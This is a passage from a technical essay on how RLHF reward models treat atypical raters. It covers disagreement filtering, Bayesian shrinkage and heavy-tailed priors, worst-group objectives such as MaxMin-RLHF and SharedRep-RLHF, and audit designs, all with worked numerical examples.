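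Zhang and colleagues found that taste or ambiguous prompts played a part in over 75% of disagreements, which seems to suggest the opposite. But their list of causes had no separate category for careless rating. Some people care about length, but when two answers differ in length, a dissenting vote may still come from someone who wasn't paying attention. The test–retest results suggest that this happens often.

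### Whose feedback is lost

Filtering out pairs that raters disagree on would do little harm if they disagreed only when they were guessing. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people judged each of 150 pairs and stated how certain they were. They agreed more when they were certain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.27 on the rest. The filter tended to remove pairs on which these people split, but they were not significantly more certain about the pairs it kept than about those it removed. With so few pairs, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but it provides no evidence that the filter mainly removed guesses.

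Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, measured how many acceptable answers developers discard by keeping only one winner. For each of 107 prompts, three people from a group of twenty Malaysians judged three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least one answer besides the winner. For example, the answer to a question about Malaysia's independence can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

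The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. The study does show that an answer can lose a vote and still be acceptable, and Chua and colleagues argue that a single score can't show which losing answers were valid.

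Filtering raters by their own consistency avoids penalising them for disagreeing with others, but it can shift the result. In PluriHarms, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter didn't clearly target a particular group, but it did favour people who see more harm. A ceiling effect may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

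Filtering by strength of preference has another drawback. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only "much better" judgements in its tests, because people were less consistent when they had called an answer slightly better. This gives a cleaner test but removes all mild preferences, including those of mild dissenters, whose estimates a prior reverses most easily.

A developer can also do the opposite and keep only the labels that contradict a general reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this to train a reward model for a minority group. The filter focuses training on the group's distinctive preferences, but it also raises the share of mistakes. Suppose the group shares the majority's preference on 80% of pairs, its members mislabel 20% of pairs of either kind, and the general model always gives the majority's preference. Correctly labelled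 differences then make up 16% of all comparisons and mistakes on shared preferences another 16%, so half of the retained labels are mistakes, compared with 20% before filtering. Asking the same people to label a sample of these comparisons again would show how many of their labels they stand by.

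## What protects atypical raters, and what does it cost?

Asking people to rate again helps separate taste from error. It also weakens the shrinkage, because each additional rating gives the rater's own data more weight. Developers who can't afford more ratings can instead change the shrinkage target, the shape of the prior or the training objective. These changes cost less, but they usually help some atypical raters and leave other people worse off.

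### More ratings

The own-data weight is n/(n + σ²/τ²), so the number of ratings needed for a given weight is

n = (σ²/τ²) · ω/(1 − ω).

With σ²/τ² = 4, as in the earlier examples, a rater needs 16 ratings for their own data to get a weight of 0.8, and 76 for a weight of 0.95. Raj's variances give a ratio of about 4.8 for the offsets of PRISM raters, so a weight of 0.8 takes about 19 scores and a weight of 0.9 takes about 43.

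Raters far from the target need more ratings than this, because the same weight leaves them with a larger bias. To keep the bias within b, a rater with deviation d needs at least (σ²/τ²)(|d|/b − 1) ratings. For a bias of 0.25, that is 28 ratings at a deviation of two units and 60 at four.

A developer can save money by collecting extra ratings only from raters whose first ratings look unusual. Suppose 1,000 raters give four ratings each, with τ² = 1 and σ² = 4. Raising everyone to 16 ratings would take 12,000 more ratings. Raising only the 200 raters whose first averages were furthest from the mean would take 2,400. This would reach 88% of the raters whose true preference is three units from the mean, but only 57% of those at two units. It would miss the others because their first four ratings happened to average closer to the mean.

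The choice of questions also affects how easily a developer can recognise an atypical rater. In the earlier example, 80% of raters belong to the majority, and raters pick their own group's answer 90% of the time. If a new rater picks B, the minority's answer, the chance that they belong to the minority rises from 20% to 69%. If they pick the minority's answer on a second such pair, it rises to 95%. A pair on which both groups agree leaves the chance at 20%. The contested comparisons that developers often discard are therefore the most useful for recognising an atypical rater, provided the developer already knows what the minority prefers. For estimating Raj's slopes, choosing answers whose model scores have twice the variance helps as much as collecting twice as many ratings.

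Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculate how much a good choice of pairs can reduce the number of comparisons needed when a system has m possible answers to a prompt. With random pairs, the number of comparisons that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to m(m − 1)/2. If every pair includes an answer that the current policy is likely to give, it is proportional to m − 1. With six answers, the factor falls from 15 to 5. These figures come from upper bounds, so the reduction in practice could be smaller.

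### A better target

Shrinking toward a group's own mean removes the bias its members share, as the volume-dependent target did for small hospitals. However, the developer has to know who belongs to the group.

In the earlier example of 100 raters with a shared deviation of 2 and an own-data weight of one half, suppose that a share q of the people labelled as members actually have the preferences of the general population. The mean of the labelled people is then (1 − q)·2 above the population mean. With q = 30%, the target is 1.4, so the real members' estimates are 0.3 too low on average and the mislabelled people's are 0.7 too high. Averaged over everyone with the label, the squared bias is q times what it was under the population target. Even a rather inaccurate label therefore reduces the total squared bias, but it biases the mislabelled people's estimates, which would have had no bias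 under the population target.

A small group's mean is also a noisy target. If members differ from each other with variance τ² and each has sampling variance V, the mean of m members has variance (τ² + V)/m. The group's mean is a better target than the population mean only if the group's shared deviation is larger than the standard error of the group's mean. With τ² and V both equal to 1, a shared deviation of 0.5 justifies a separate target only for groups of more than eight people.

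Since nobody knows the shared deviation beforehand, the usual solution is to shrink the group mean as well. With the variance of 0.1 between group means assumed earlier, the group of 100 gets a weight of 0.83 on its own mean, but a group of three gets only 0.13. If the shared deviation is 2, the remaining average bias is 0.17 for members of the large group and 0.87 for members of the small one, hardly better than the original 1.0. Shrinkage therefore affects an unusual small group the same way it affects an unusual rater with few ratings.

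A developer can also predict each rater's preference from several traits and shrink toward the prediction. Morris and Lysy give the James–Stein shrinkage factor for r coefficients fitted to k hospitals or raters as 1 − ω̂ = (k − r − 2)/S, where S now measures the scatter around the predictions. Each coefficient lowers the numerator by one. With ten hospitals and eight coefficients, the numerator is zero and there is no shrinkage. With 1,394 raters and seven coefficients, the reduction is negligible.

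The benefit of shrinking raters toward the average for people who share their traits depends on how much of the variance those traits explain. For PRISM raters with three scores each, shrinking toward the average for their gender would lower the expected squared error by only about 1%. If the traits explained half of the variance, the reduction would be 38%. Demographic traits seem to explain too little to help much here, so grouping people by their choices is more promising.

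In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) clustered 60 simulated raters by the wording and length of the answers they had chosen, then trained a separate reward model for each cluster. The raters preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and the clusters matched these groups only partly, scoring 0.44 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy still rose from 41% to 69% for one group, from 40% to 73% for another and from 56% to 64% for the third.

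The paper calls the third group the majority, but each group had 20 raters. The results therefore show that imperfect clusters can help when tastes conflict, but not that they help when one taste is rare. A rare taste would also be harder to find, because a handful of people may not form a cluster of their own.

### Priors with heavier tails

A developer who has no idea which raters are unusual can use a prior that expects a few large deviations. Let x be a rater's own average, measured from the shrinkage target, and let m(x) be the density of such averages over all raters. For any prior with normal noise, the estimate of the rater's deviation is

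x + V · (the slope of ln m at x).

*Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (Bhadra and Polson, 2026) uses this formula to compare priors. Under a normal prior, the slope is −x/(τ² + V), so the pull toward the target grows in proportion to x. The horseshoe prior gives each case its own variance, usually small but occasionally very large. When x is large, its pull fades as 2V/x, and the pull of a Student-t prior with ν degrees of freedom fades as V(ν + 1)/x. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) proves that the pull declines similarly for a wider family of heavy-tailed priors.

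The table shows the estimates when true preferences and noise both have a variance of 1. The Student-t distribution has three degrees of freedom. In the last column, preferences are normally distributed and the noise is heavy-tailed.

| Rater's own average | Both normal | Student-t preferences | Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
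| 5 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.58 | 0.42 |

For an extreme rater whose deviation is 5, the Student-t prior preserves four fifths of the deviation, while the normal prior preserves half. The Student-t prior never shrinks an estimate by more than about 1.5, much like the fixed cap in limited translation. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) describes a similar contrast for a single observation at 10 among others that are pure noise. Shrinking all the observations by the same factor reduces that one to about 5, while the horseshoe prior hardly changes it.

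The Student-t prior's heavy tails help strong dissenters but make things worse for mild ones. For a moderate rater with an average of 1, this prior keeps only a third of the deviation. *Achieving Parsimony in Bayesian VARs with the Horseshoe Prior* (2017) explains that the Student-t curve is more sharply peaked around zero than the normal one, so it shrinks small signals harder. This can change which answer scores higher. If the population's average gap is +1 in favour of A, B scores higher for a dissenter only when their own average is below −1.0 under a normal prior, or below about −1.4 under the Student-t prior.

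Heavy-tailed priors also preserve extreme noise. If a rater's average of 5 is due to chance and the true deviation is zero, the Student-t prior leaves an error of 4.0, compared with 2.5 under the normal prior. Bhadra and Polson suggest that the horseshoe limits the harm from one corrupted value. But their theorem limits the distance between the estimate and the raw value, so when the raw value is corrupted, the estimate stays close to the corrupted value.

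If instead the noise has heavy tails, the right estimate for the same rater is 1.0. Each average is the sum of a preference and noise, so the last two columns assume the same distribution of averages. We can't tell from one average per person which column applies, however many raters there are. Bell and Huang (2006), in *Using the t-distribution to Deal with Outliers in Small Area Estimation*, raise this problem for survey estimates of poverty in US states, warning that outliers in the true values and in the survey errors have very different implications. For raters, we can use repeated ratings to tell which column applies.

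*A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) uses a prior made of two normal distributions with the same centre, one narrow and one wide. Chakraborty, Datta and Mandal fitted it to poverty rates in 3,141 US counties, using food-stamp participation to predict each rate. About 7% of counties belonged to the wide distribution, whose variance was more than ten times that of the narrow one. The estimated variance was 0.0009 with a single normal distribution and 0.00054 for the narrow part of the mixture. Separating the outliers allows stronger shrinkage for ordinary counties as well as weaker shrinkage for unusual ones.

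A mixture prior can also give a cluster its own centre. Suppose 90% of raters are centred on 0 and 10% on 4, with a variance of 1 within each group and V = 1. A rater whose own average is 2 gets an estimate of 1.2, because the rater probably belongs to the large group. A rater whose average is 4 gets 3.7, whereas a prior containing only the large group would give 2.0. A member of the large group whose average is 4 by chance gets 3.7 too. The developer also has to estimate the second centre, which again requires enough raters in the small group to detect it.

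The evidence here on heavy-tailed priors comes from surveys and disease maps, not from reward models. Bhadra and Polson found that smoothing lip cancer rates in Scottish districts toward those of neighbouring districts gave the best predictions for held-out districts, while the horseshoe, a heavy-tailed prior, was useful for flagging exceptional ones. When a good target is available, shrinking toward it may therefore improve accuracy more than using a heavier-tailed prior.

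### Weighting errors differently

Instead of changing its assumptions about raters, a developer can change how much each error counts. If every rater has the same V and the same ω, the weight that minimises a weighted average of squared errors is

ω = D/(D + V),

where D is the weighted average of d². Caring more about atypical raters therefore has the same effect as assuming a larger between-rater variance, and the developer doesn't have to identify anyone.

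For example, when τ² = V = 1, counting errors ten times as heavily for the 8% of raters whom ordinary shrinkage hurts raises the best own-data weight from 0.50 to 0.72. The expected squared error falls from 2.50 to 1.22 for a rater three units from the mean, but rises from 0.25 to 0.52 for a rater at the mean and from 0.50 to 0.60 on average across all raters.

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, goes further by training the language model for whichever group is worst off. To form the groups, it assigns each user to the reward model that best explains all of that user's choices, refits each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the language model, it calculates each group's average reward and updates the model to raise the lowest one.

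Protecting the worst-off group can leave far fewer users satisfied overall when everyone gets the same policy. Suppose 80% of users want A, 20% want B, and getting the preferred answer is worth the same to everybody. A policy that always gives A satisfies 80% of users. The policy that does best for the worst-off group gives each answer half the time and satisfies 50%. If the system knows which group a user belongs to, it can satisfy everyone.

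Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on groups of users simulated by GPT-4. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42%. On one pair of groups, a language model trained with the single reward model at 10:1 beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF raised these win rates to 57.5% and 60%, so the majority was no worse off.

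This comparison probably makes MaxMin-RLHF look better than it is, because it seems to have learned its groups from evenly divided users. Its advantage for the second group over a single reward trained on a 1:1 mixture was 8 points on this pair and only 2 to 3 points on two others. The test used 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The method also needs rewards to be comparable between groups, but preference comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward. Adding a constant to every reward in one group can therefore make the other group always the worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) acknowledges this and fixes the level by restricting the form of the reward, so the result depends partly on that restriction.

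### Sharing features between groups

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward for each group, so a small group's reward is noisy. In a longer version of their paper, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) report that the method gave the two groups roughly equal results only once the minority's share reached about 20%. Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, gives each group its own weights on shared features, much as Barreto and colleagues did for individual raters. All the data help estimate the features, and policy training still aims to raise the worst-off group's reward.

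They simulated two groups on each task. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted mainly positive ones. For school maths, the majority wanted mainly short answers and the minority wanted mainly step-by-step guidance. The table gives the average score of each policy by each group's own standard:

| Task and minority share | Minority, MaxMin | Minority, SharedRep | Majority, MaxMin | Majority, SharedRep |
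|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Reviews, 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| Reviews, 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Maths, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Maths, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| Maths, 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| Maths, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

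On reviews, sharing features helped both groups at every minority share. On maths, it helped the minority when its share was small and hurt it at 15% and 20%. One would expect this pattern because sharing features is a form of pooling, which reduces noise for a group with little data but restricts a group with enough data to learn its own reward. However, the maths results are erratic. The minority's MaxMin score was 0.239 at a share of 1% and only 0.137 at 5%, which suggests large differences between training runs.

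The majority's largest loss came in a third experiment, on dialogue, where the majority wanted mainly harmless answers and the minority wanted only helpful ones. With a minority share of 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 and lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority was the worst-off group here, so the loss fell on the people the objective is supposed to protect. None of these experiments included an ordinary single-reward policy, so they don't show how much a majority loses when a developer chooses the worst-group objective over a single reward.

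Brodkey and colleagues' method learns one policy that can answer members of different groups differently. They compare each group's result with the best that any fixed policy could do for that group, which avoids comparing rewards between groups. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average benefit divided by the benefit the group gets, so 1.08 means that the best fixed policy would be 8% better. On human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that gave everyone the same policy.

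The developer has to define the groups in advance and recognise their members when the system is in use, but a user can belong to several groups. The data needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users, so the same guarantee requires ten times as much data if that group makes up 1% of users as it does if the group makes up 10%.

### Auditing for atypical raters

An average error can't show whether any of these protections works. An audit should break errors down by how atypical the rater is and by how many ratings the estimate used. It should then compare them with the errors from estimating each rater separately and from using one common estimate for everyone.

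Regression toward the mean makes it easy to mismeasure how atypical a rater is. An auditor who selects raters with extreme averages also selects for extreme noise, so the audit needs three separate sets of ratings: one to identify unusual raters, one to fit the estimates, and one to measure the error.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose each rater gives three sets of four ratings, with τ² = 1 and V = 1 for each set. The developer fits the shrunk estimates to the first set. The auditor then selects raters whose average in one of the sets is 3 units above the target:

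| Set used to select raters | Set used as the truth | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| First | First | −1.50 |
| First | Second | 0.00 |
| Second | Second | −2.25 |
| Second | Third | −0.75 |

Only the last row gives the real bias for the selected people, whose true preferences average 1.5 units above the target. The second row is the most misleading because it looks like a proper held-out test. That test groups people by their average in the fitting data, and shrinkage is designed to be right on average within each such group. It therefore shows no bias at any distance from the target, even though the estimates for raters with truly unusual preferences are too close to the target.

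The same precaution applies to comparisons, where the auditor would sort raters by support rate. If the auditor uses the same choices to calculate support rates and to test the model, a careless choice both lowers the rater's support rate and counts as a prediction error. Careless raters then look like people with rare tastes whom the model serves badly.

The auditor should refit the model to 4, 8 and 16 ratings from the same people to see the effect of the number of ratings. Comparing people who gave few ratings with people who gave many would mix the effect of having more ratings with any difference in taste between the two groups. If errors persist as each person's ratings increase, that would suggest they come from the majority's weight in training rather than from a prior.

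The audit uses up ratings that could have improved the estimates, although the auditor can rotate the three sets through the roles. It also needs many raters. In a normal population like the one above, only about 3% of people, or about 47 of 1,394, have a four-rating average at least 3 units from the target in either direction. If the auditor combines both directions, counting every error toward the target as negative, the standard error for such a group is about 0.17, which is small enough to detect a bias of 0.75. The test can't include people with only one or two ratings, so for them the auditor has to rely on groups defined by something other than their ratings, as with the small hospitals.
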